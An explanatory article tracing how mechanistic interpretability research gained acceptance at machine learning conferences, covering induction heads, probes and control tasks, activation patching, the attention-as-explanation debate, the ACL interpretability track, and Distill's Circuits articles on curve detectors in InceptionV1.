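# How mechanistic interpretability was accepted at mainstream machine learning conferences

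## What mechanistic interpretability is, and what acceptance at a conference means

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. The name also refers to a community of researchers, many of whom came to the subject through AI safety, research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. MI developed on websites and internet forums, and later appeared in papers and workshops at the main machine learning conferences. People disagree about how much it owed to an older group of language researchers, and about whether its success made AI safety a respectable academic subject. Some of this disagreement arises because people use "mechanistic" and "acceptance" in different senses.

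### Weights, activations and one small example

A neural network is a long calculation. It turns an input into lists of numbers, then multiplies, adds and rescales them, layer after layer, to produce an output. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. Anyone can download the language model Llama-2-7b and read all of its roughly seven billion weights, along with every activation, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

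A language model may read "A B A" and predict "B", where each letter stands for a token (a word or word fragment). For example, if a story has mentioned "Mira Tolland" once, the model is likely to predict "Tolland" after the next "Mira". Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, by giving it many repeated pairs and counting the correct completions, but two models with the same score may calculate their answers differently. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the network involved and what each one does.

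Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave such an explanation for this behaviour in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They traced it to pairs of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A head in an early layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the activations at B include information about A. A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the final A against that information, takes in information from B's position, and raises the model's score for B as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. B and the second A start out with no information in common, so a single step would have nothing to match. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with random tokens, where no memorised phrase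 could help.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether those activations encode some property. Here, researchers would collect the activations at B over many texts and train the probe to predict the token before it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on two Llama models in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. The probes could usually identify the previous token, but they did much less well at the last token of a name or of a word that spans several tokens. A successful probe shows that the activations at B contain information about A, but not that the model uses it.

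Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one to see how the output changes. For example, the clean prompt could be A B A and the corrupted prompt C D A, where nothing favours B. If the model works exactly as described above, pasting the induction head's clean output into the corrupted run makes B likely again, so that output is enough to restore the behaviour. Pasting in only the early head's clean output leaves B unlikely, because the corrupted prompt contains no B to copy. But pasting the early head's corrupted output into the clean run removes the trace of A and makes the prediction of B fail, so the early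 head is necessary but not sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and they warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts compared.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* on four real models, each with about seven to eight billion weights. They repeated a string of random tokens, corrupted the first copy, patched in the clean output of one head at a time, and scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right next token. When they disabled the highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words, apparently using a separate set of heads that copy whole words.

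A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. For A B A, the circuit is the early head, the induction head and the connection from the first to the second. One can check a circuit by disabling its parts and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on a task with artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a 3-billion-weight model did badly but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding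 AI from the Inside*, say that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance.

The last tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. For any one input, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers hope each direction, called a feature, stands for something a person can name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a small two-layer model that became active on the second "black" in a text that had already contained "blackboard". It meant roughly "'board' comes next, by repetition", and they found hundreds like it for other tokens. So with A B A, an SAE would ideally find a "B comes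 next" feature at the final A. The SAE's version of the layer's output loses some information. Substituting it for the original output in that model recovered 87 per cent of the predictive performance lost by setting the output to zero.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Whether all of these tools are mechanistic depends on who is using the term. Chris Olah coined it in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks, and its meaning has since drifted. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses in *Mechanistic?*.

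In the narrow technical sense, MI is research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate activations that explain all or part of how it turns input into output. In the broad technical sense, MI is any research that describes a model's internals, with or without a causal claim. In the narrow cultural sense, MI is any research that the MI community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers in this sense by asking whether the lead authors entered the field through the MI or AI safety community, or have close ties to the interpretability researchers who publish with the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the broad cultural sense, MI is another name for interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

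The clearest example of the difference is ROME, a 2022 paper that used activation patching to find where a language model stores a fact and then edited the fact. Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, credited activation patching to ROME in a guide to the field that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he classed the technique as MI but the paper as something else.

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
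|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues on induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ROME | Yes | Yes | No, by Nanda's guide | Yes |
| A probe for the previous token, with no intervention | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| A map of which input words mattered most | No | No | Depends on the authors | Yes |

Even the top row is open to dispute, because some researchers want to reserve the term for a complete causal path from input to output, and induction heads are only part of such a path.

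Any count of "MI papers" depends on the definition used, and definitions differ. Barez and colleagues require both engagement with a model's internals and a causal claim backed by intervention, so they consider a plain probe mechanistic only once someone uses its result to change the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited any work that advances the use of internal states to understand networks, which includes plain probes. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 edition at ICML, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, defines the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which covers most interpretability research. The classification of individual methods has changed too. In 2024 the organisers of the first ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop called representation engineering, which reads and steers directions in a model's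 activations, a "non-mechanistic" baseline for MI to beat. But Barez and colleagues list steering among the interventions that make an analysis mechanistic.

The choice of definition can change the field's apparent history as well as the number of papers counted. Counting by method includes many papers that language researchers wrote before the term existed, so the field looks older and its growth steadier. If we count only papers that use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", the field appears to begin in 2020 and then grow rapidly, partly because language researchers adopted the label for work they were already doing. A rise in this second count is therefore weak evidence that conferences changed what they were willing to accept.

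### How machine learning publishes

In machine learning, the most prestigious places to publish are conferences rather than journals, unlike in most academic fields. The three main general conferences are NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). Language research has its own conferences, mainly ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing).

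Papers in a conference's main track, its fully peer-reviewed programme, count most for a career. Several referees read each submission, the authors can usually reply, and most submissions are rejected. Doctoral students need main-track papers for academic jobs, where hiring committees count them.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online, usually on the server arXiv, without peer review. It establishes who had a result first, and others can cite it immediately. A widely cited preprint may help its authors more than a conference paper that few people read, but a student can't count on a preprint being widely cited.

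Many conferences run their reviewing through a website called OpenReview, which can make the referees' reports public. ICLR publishes the reports even for rejected papers. Outsiders can then see what the referees objected to, which for a young field is often more informative than the decision alone.

Workshops are one-day meetings on a single subject, attached to a conference. The ICML call for 2026 describes them as an informal forum for emerging questions. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose 44 of 247 proposals, including Mechanistic Interpretability. There had been about 150 proposals the year before. They made the whole selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They cut the list to about 70 by checking speakers, schedules, organisers and relevance, and admit that the final choice partly reflected their "personal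 taste as scientists". They were judging proposals for events, months before anyone had submitted papers to the workshops.

Workshop papers get lighter review and earn less credit than main-track papers. At Actionable Interpretability, a 2025 ICML workshop, reviewers did not know the authors' names, but authors could not respond to the reviews. Most such workshops are non-archival, which means they do not formally publish the papers, so authors can submit the same work to a main track. This helps newcomers, who get comments, a poster and a line on the CV before submitting to a main track. The same work can also appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a main-track paper, so anyone who doesn't check for duplicates will count it three times.

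BlackboxNLP, the yearly workshop on interpreting neural networks for language, accepts both archival and non-archival papers. According to its *Call for Papers* for 2026, archival papers of up to eight pages get double-blind review and are published in the proceedings, after which they cannot appear elsewhere. Two-page abstracts are non-archival and get no double-blind review. An archival BlackboxNLP paper is therefore a formal publication, unlike a paper at the ICML or NeurIPS workshops on MI.

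### Four things "acceptance" can mean

In the plainest sense, acceptance means that a conference's main track accepts papers on mechanistic interpretability. The referees have judged those papers new and sound enough, but they have not judged the field as a whole. They can accept a paper for its mathematics or experiments whatever they think of the research programme behind it.

A workshop is a different kind of recognition. It means the conference's workshop chairs thought the subject would draw an audience and trusted the organisers to run the day. This is some evidence of interest in the subject, but very little evidence that the results are right.

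Other researchers can also adopt a field's methods without a conference accepting the work first. Anthropic, the AI company where Olsson and most of her co-authors worked, self-published the induction heads paper in March 2022. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by researchers at Northeastern University, later built partly on that paper's measure of how strongly a head attends to the token it is about to copy. Even so, in November 2026 Barez and colleagues coloured the citations in their chart of methods according to whether the work had been formally published.

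Respect for the AI safety aims behind the work is the hardest of the four to observe, and it can be missing when the others are present. Olsson and colleagues open with the safety problems of increasingly capable models, whereas the Northeastern researchers open with how people read, and compare a model whose induction heads they have disabled to patients with a form of dyslexia. Researchers can use the findings about induction heads without sharing the worry about catastrophe. ICML's advice to people proposing workshops for 2026 lists "AI Safety" as a topic that may have broad interest but is unlikely to make a proposal stand out. This suggests that the subject was no embarrassment at ICML by then, but it doesn't show whether the people who run the conference share the fear of losing control over advanced AI.

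## How language researchers built an interpretability field, 2016 to 2020

When Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, had been looking inside neural networks for at least four years. They already held a yearly workshop on the subject, and that summer ACL added an interpretability track.

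Older language software used features that people had chosen by hand, such as a word's part of speech, so researchers could see what information it used. Neural networks learn their own numerical features instead, which gave language researchers a particular reason to look inside them. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe much of the new work as an attempt to find out how networks capture the linguistic concepts that used to be features. Some researchers disliked giving up linguistic knowledge and wanted to build it back into the networks.

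Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused analyses to 2016. Most of these dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg, for example, tested whether such a network could make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the letters from the lawyer are", the noun nearest the verb is singular, so the network has to keep track of "letters" to choose "are". Interest grew when the Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, came to dominate the rankings on standard language tasks and people wanted to know why it worked so well.

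### The first BlackboxNLP

Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop at EMNLP in October 2018. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), their report on the workshop, records 75 submissions and more than 600 conference attendees who signed up. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience, and the workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. Saphra had presented work there, so this is an insider's account, but the number of sign-ups supports the claim that the workshop was popular.

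The submissions fell into four main groups. Some researchers changed a network's input and measured how its performance changed. Others tested what they could decode from its activations. A third group redesigned networks to make them easier to explain, and a fourth trained networks on simplified or artificial languages, such as strings of matching brackets. Only some of this work would count as MI, even in the broad technical sense, because testing only inputs and outputs doesn't examine a network's internals.

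The study that won best paper at the first workshop combined reading a model's activations with a causal test of them. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and traced when and where the model encoded that information. When a probe gave the wrong answer, they adjusted the activations in the direction that would have corrected it, and the model's predictions of the text improved.

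Alishahi and colleagues were less happy with how people judged such results. Researchers had no agreed way to evaluate an analysis method, and several submissions only checked whether the findings matched intuition. The organisers still hoped the field would "become accepted as part of mainstream NLP", and they wanted more rigorous, quantitative evaluation to help it do so.

### How a probe can mislead

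At the 2018 workshop, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman showed that probes could predict parts of speech quite accurately from recurrent networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about grammar. The activations of these networks still preserved the identity of nearby words, and a probe with enough training examples could learn the rest itself. This result was awkward for the usual argument for probing, which was that if a probe can predict a property, the network must encode it.

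Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose activations many other systems used as input, and with a standard collection of English sentences in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" happens to draw "past-tense verb", then every "dog" in the data counts as a past-tense verb. Nothing ELMo has learned about grammar can help with this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure they proposed is:

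selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high value suggests that the probe's success reflects something in the activations beyond word identity. With a low value, the probe may simply have memorised the answers. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
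| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes scored about equally well on the real tags, but the large one did nearly as well on random ones, so its 97.3 per cent is very weak evidence about ELMo. The same kind of large probe scored 92.3 per cent on a second task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, and 93.0 per cent on the random version. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

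The control could also change a conclusion about the language model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), an advantage other researchers had already noted. But selectivity was lower for the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4. One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so memorising helps a probe more there.

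Control tasks still require a researcher to decide how large a probe to use and how to constrain it, and Hewitt and Liang found no setting that worked everywhere. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov tried to avoid this tuning in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measured how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already had the activations. The message length reflects the probe's complexity as well as its errors, so memorising makes it longer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a more basic objection to control tasks. Its new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper explained that the method wrongly assumes the activations contain nothing useful for the random task, when they contain information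 about which word is present.

Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey of MI. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early positions worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed their controls.

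Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information it encodes. Much of the field's work from 2019 on addressed that question.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Attention seemed to offer an easier answer, because the network itself produces a weight for every input word. The weights add up to one, and a high weight means that the network takes in more from that position. People drew heat maps of these weights and offered them as explanations. For example, if a film review classifier put most of its weight on "dreadful", they might conclude that it called the review negative because of that word.

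Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first measured each word's importance in other ways, such as deleting it and seeing how much the output changed. In most cases, these measures agreed only weakly with the attention weights. They then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction, within one percentage point for the classification tasks. They often found some. If the network makes the same prediction whether it attends to "the" or to "dreadful", they argued, the original heat map can't be *the* reason for the prediction.

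Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had made up new attention weights for each text separately. A trained network has to compute its attention weights from the text, using the same parameters every time, so finding strange weights for one text doesn't show that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This was harder, and how well it worked depended on the dataset.

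They added two checks. First, they set all the attention weights to be equal. This barely changed accuracy on two news-classification tasks, so the attention layer was contributing very little there and should not have been expected to explain anything. Second, they gave the attention weights to a much simpler model that processed each word in isolation. The original network's weights helped this model more than the adversarial ones did, which suggests that the original weights carried real information about which words mattered.

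Neither side won outright, partly because they wanted different things from an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace much of the dispute to whether an explanation must by definition be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its output, or can be merely plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. A heat map with many equally good rivals fails Jain and Wallace's standard, but by a looser one it may still be a useful account of what the model did. Wiegreffe is a party to the dispute, but the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations became common in the field, and it applies just as well to circuits and features as to heat maps. The BlackboxNLP organisers had similarly warned in their report that a reason people find sensible need not be the one that caused the model's decision.

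### Interventions

The more direct way to find out whether a model uses something is to change it. In 2019, Voita and others removed attention heads from translation networks to see which ones mattered. In 2020, two groups brought in more formal methods.

*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, by Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues, applied a method from other sciences to GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering blood pressure, for example, the method estimates how much of the reduction happens that way and how much happens in other ways. In the paper, the cause was a word in the prompt, the effect was a gender-biased prediction, and the possible mediators were the model's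 neurons and attention heads.

Take the prompt "The nurse said that", and let y be the probability of "he" next divided by the probability of "she". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "he" 4 per cent and "she" 20 per cent, so y is 0.2. After changing "nurse" to "man", it gives "he" 30 per cent and "she" 3 per cent, so y is 10. The total effect of the change is

10 / 0.2 − 1 = 49

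To find the indirect effect through one neuron, the researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it had when the word was "man". If y rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.3 / 0.2 − 1 = 0.5, and this neuron accounts for very little of the bias. To find the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but keep the neuron at its "nurse" value.

The middle step is activation patching, described earlier for induction heads. Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. On sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun, intervening on about ten of the 144 attention heads in a small GPT-2 model had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

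Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts started from a hypothesis about the whole calculation. They studied inference between sentences that differ in one word. "She is holding a dog" implies "she is holding an animal". Negation reverses the direction, so "she is not holding an animal" implies "she is not holding a dog". A very short algorithm gets this right by determining which of the two words is more general, then reversing the answer if there is a negation.

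They built a dataset of 2,678 such sentence pairs and fine-tuned BERT, a widely used Transformer from Google, on them. To test whether BERT stored the result of the first step, they copied the activation at a candidate location from a run on one pair into a run on a second pair. If that location holds the relation between the two words, BERT should then answer as if the second pair contained the first pair's words but kept its own negation. The algorithm predicts the answer after every such swap, and its predictions held within some groups of examples, the largest with about a hundred pairs, but not across the whole dataset, so they wrote in their title that such models "partially embed" the theory.

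Both studies meet the narrow technical definition of MI because they make causal claims about intermediate activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe them as the first applications of activation patching to neural networks. Nanda's guide instead credited ROME, which came two years later, and this omission later contributed to complaints that the MI community was repeating older work. But the two literatures were never completely separate, since Belinkov co-wrote both the gender-bias study and ROME.

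### A track at ACL

In 2020, ACL opened an area for interpretability research in its main programme. Each area has its own senior chairs, who pick the area chairs and adjust which reviewers get which papers. Interpretability researchers therefore had a better chance of getting reviewers who knew their methods and didn't expect every paper to present a more accurate system.

The *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* (Chai, Schluter and Tetreault, 2020) lists interpretability as one of four new tracks at the conference, along with ethics, theory and a special theme on the state of the field. The co-chairs gave a practical reason for it and did not mention catastrophic risk. They wrote that while people were pushing for better performance, understanding how the best models behave "becomes critical".

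ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) records that the new track received 95 submissions and accepted 29, or 30.5 per cent. The comparable rate for the whole conference was 25.2 per cent, as both figures exclude withdrawn papers and those rejected without review. At that rate the track would have had 24 accepted papers, five fewer than it did. The difference is too small to show that referees favoured the subject, though they clearly weren't hostile to it. The number of submissions is also an unreliable measure of interest, because the chairs moved 500 to 600 papers between tracks.

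Interpretability drew high interest from attendees at the conference, which took place online. It had the highest median number of views of any area, according to a chart by Yoav Goldberg that the blogger tayciryahmed reproduced. In two years, the researchers had gone from a workshop whose organisers hoped for acceptance to a regular place in the main programme of their field's leading conference.

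### Why machine learning conferences took little notice

General machine learning, however, paid more attention to vision than to language. In *Against Monodomainism*, Saphra searched the ICML 2020 papers and found 541 that cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and 169 that cited the Association for Computational Linguistics or its conferences. The vision count was more than three times as large, even though it covered only one conference. The gap was wider for datasets. MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, appeared in 264 papers, while two common language datasets together appeared in 16.

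Saphra compares this to the distinction in linguistics between unmarked forms, which are the plain words, and marked forms, which have something added. In machine learning, images were the unmarked case. Someone who studied image classifiers could say they worked on machine learning, while someone who studied language models worked on an "application". A finding about how a network handles plural subjects would then look like a finding about English, even if it revealed something general about networks.

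The counts are rough because they come from Google Scholar searches, and vision was a large field that would have drawn many citations anyway. They also measure attention to language research in general rather than to interpretability. A second obstacle concerned interpretability itself. In computer vision the word mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, and by 2020 a series of papers had shown that these maps could be unreliable. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had mostly used other methods, including probes, attention maps and the study of single neurons. A machine learning researcher who had lost faith in saliency maps might never have come across these other methods.

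Machine learning conferences also accepted some of this work. ICLR published a probing study of sentence representations by Yossi Adi and colleagues in 2017, and work by Anthony Bau, Belinkov and others on finding and controlling important neurons in translation networks in 2019. The gender-bias study appeared at NeurIPS in 2020. If papers are classified by method, main-track acceptance of research on the insides of language models began before MI had a name. But these conferences had nothing like the ACL track, where such papers would have been expected.

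### What the field meant to the rest of NLP

Interpretability research was popular in NLP, but people in the field often complained that they learned little from it about how to build better systems. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested the complaint in three ways. They built a graph of 185,384 papers, made up of the ACL and EMNLP papers from 2018 to 2023, the works these cited, and the works that cited them. They surveyed 138 people. They also annotated 556 papers from the graph by hand, using their titles and abstracts. Their category, "interpretability and analysis", includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, even purely behavioural tests, so it is much wider than MI.

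The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than in any other track that existed throughout that period. Part of that growth may come from relabelling, because Mosbach and colleagues also counted papers from a 2023 EMNLP track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models". The papers were fairly well cited. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

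Most citations of interpretability papers came from other kinds of research. To count them across the whole citation graph, the researchers used a program that guessed each paper's subject. In a check by hand, it missed more than half of the interpretability papers, which would make some citations from inside the field look like citations from outside. But when the researchers repeated the count using only papers whose track they knew, 1,437 of 2,283 citations, or 63 per cent, still came from other tracks. Other subfields had similar shares, so the result shows that interpretability was a normal part of NLP rather than an unusually influential one.

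A citation may be only a polite mention, so the hand annotation is a somewhat better measure of actual use. Of 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on the field's ten most cited works, over a third proposed new methods, for example for reducing bias. The influence was weaker among the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 of which showed no strong influence from the field, according to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. The researchers conclude that the most influential work in NLP cites interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

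In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents called the research important, and 60 per cent of those working in other areas said it gave them ideas. Most thought that progress in NLP would have been possible without it, but slower. The people who worked on interpretability or read the most of it rated its contribution lower than others did. Perhaps they knew more of the average papers, while outsiders knew the famous ones.

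These answers come only from people who chose to respond. Doctoral students made up 41 per cent of them, and only five were full professors, who have more say over hiring and conference policy. The survey ran in the spring of 2024, and its examples of interpretability concepts included induction heads and the "residual stream", both of which Anthropic's researchers had made popular. Respondents were therefore judging the older NLP research and the newer MI work together. The citation graph can't separate the two either. It is good evidence that interpretability had become an established part of NLP by 2023, but it shows little about how machine learning conferences received either body of work, because its starting set leaves out ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR and BlackboxNLP.

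A quarter of those who answered the question about what was missing wanted more of a big picture. About a tenth mentioned the lack of agreed and trustworthy methods, which the BlackboxNLP organisers had called a major challenge five years earlier.

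## Distill, the Circuits articles and publication outside peer review, 2017 to 2022

Chris Olah and the colleagues who started mechanistic interpretability with him worked on images rather than language. They published their early results in Distill, an online journal that Olah co-founded partly because he worried that academics did not take his kind of work seriously.

Olah, then at Google Brain, had dropped out of university and become known for his blog, colah.github.io, which explained deep learning with unusually good diagrams. People had read its articles more than two million times. But in March 2017 he wrote there that his work often "felt illegitimate in some way", since he mostly explained other people's discoveries in a field that rewarded making new ones. He said he would stop posting his deep learning articles on the blog and co-edit Distill, which he hoped would make such explanations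 count as "a real academic contribution". He also wanted to share credit more fairly, because readers tend to credit a personal blog's owner, whereas Distill listed authors and affiliations at the top, as an ordinary paper does.

### A journal for work that did not fit in a PDF

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the launch of *Distill* on Google's research blog and blamed part of the problem on other journals and conferences publishing PDFs, which can't hold interactive diagrams. Distill's article on momentum, a way of speeding up training, let readers change the settings and see how the training path changed. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research supported the launch. Distill's home page also said that people needed to understand machine learning techniques to control them safely, and in 2019 the journal published an essay called *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

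Distill had an unusual form of peer review. According to its instructions for authors, an editor first decided whether a submission was suitable, then brought in outside reviewers to judge its scientific integrity, the quality of its communication and whether it advanced the field's discussions. The reviewers commented on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and their comments became public when the article did. Readers could raise further objections after publication, and Distill could display serious ones in the article's margin. Editors couldn't handle their own submissions.

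The journal was very small. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* and its pages for earlier years list 43 items from 2016, when Distill began informally, to 2021. Two only introduce collections, and Olah co-wrote 20 of the other 41 articles. By comparison, NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 alone. But in August 2018, when the journal had published 12 papers, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. The editors calculated that this would put it in the top 2 per cent of academic journals, though they admitted that the comparison favoured a journal with so few papers.

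### The Circuits articles

By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, where he led a group trying to reverse-engineer a single network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. It has about 10,000 neurons, units that each produce one number for each position in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the group's first article, appeared in March and presented three claims as speculative: networks contain features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

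The third claim had the least support. Olah and colleagues had seen a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several vision networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

By April 2021, eight more articles had followed. They formed a "thread", a format Distill was trying out for short pieces on a narrow subject, and Distill scrutinised them less than its full papers. Authors already in the thread chose what to add, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. On its page for the thread, Distill called the contents "early stage exploratory research" and promised critical commentary by experts in neighbouring fields, but the page lists nine articles, all co-written by Olah, and no commentary.

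The group's most careful work was on curve detectors. Researchers already agreed that vision networks detect edges, but many doubted that single neurons detect more complicated things, such as ears or cars. Curves fall between the two in complexity. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in an early layer that each appeared to respond to curves facing a particular way.

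The researchers first used a program that adjusted the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. It produced curves every time, even when they set it to produce varied images. This is causal evidence, because everything in the image is there to raise the neuron's activation. But it shows only what activates the neuron most, and the neuron might also respond weakly to something else.

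To check this, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The strongest responses came from curves, but strong responses were rare. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The researchers suspected that Cammarata had missed faint curves in many of the other images, and they often found some when they visualised what had excited the neuron. They may well have been right, but the labels aren't much of an independent check if the researchers can put any disagreement down to a labelling mistake.

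Next they rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. Its response weakened as the curve turned, and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also drew artificial curves, some of which produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change the response greatly, so they called the neurons fragile.

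These tests consider only the neuron's inputs and outputs. For the circuits argument, the researchers also had to examine the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with a five-by-five grid of weights for each one. When the earlier detector responds to a similar orientation, the positive weights in its grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve that have the right orientation at each point along the larger curve it detects. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at these points, which make the neuron less likely to fire. Later neurons combine the outputs of the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals.

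Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they thought InceptionV1 used. On artificial curves, the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. This is probably the strongest evidence that they had read InceptionV1's weights correctly, because a misreading would have been unlikely to produce a working copy.

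Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they said they had understood the basics at first glance. Other neurons were harder to understand. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. They also found a neuron that detected only cars, whose information the next layer spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as the features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together. The sparse autoencoders described earlier are meant to separate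 these features.

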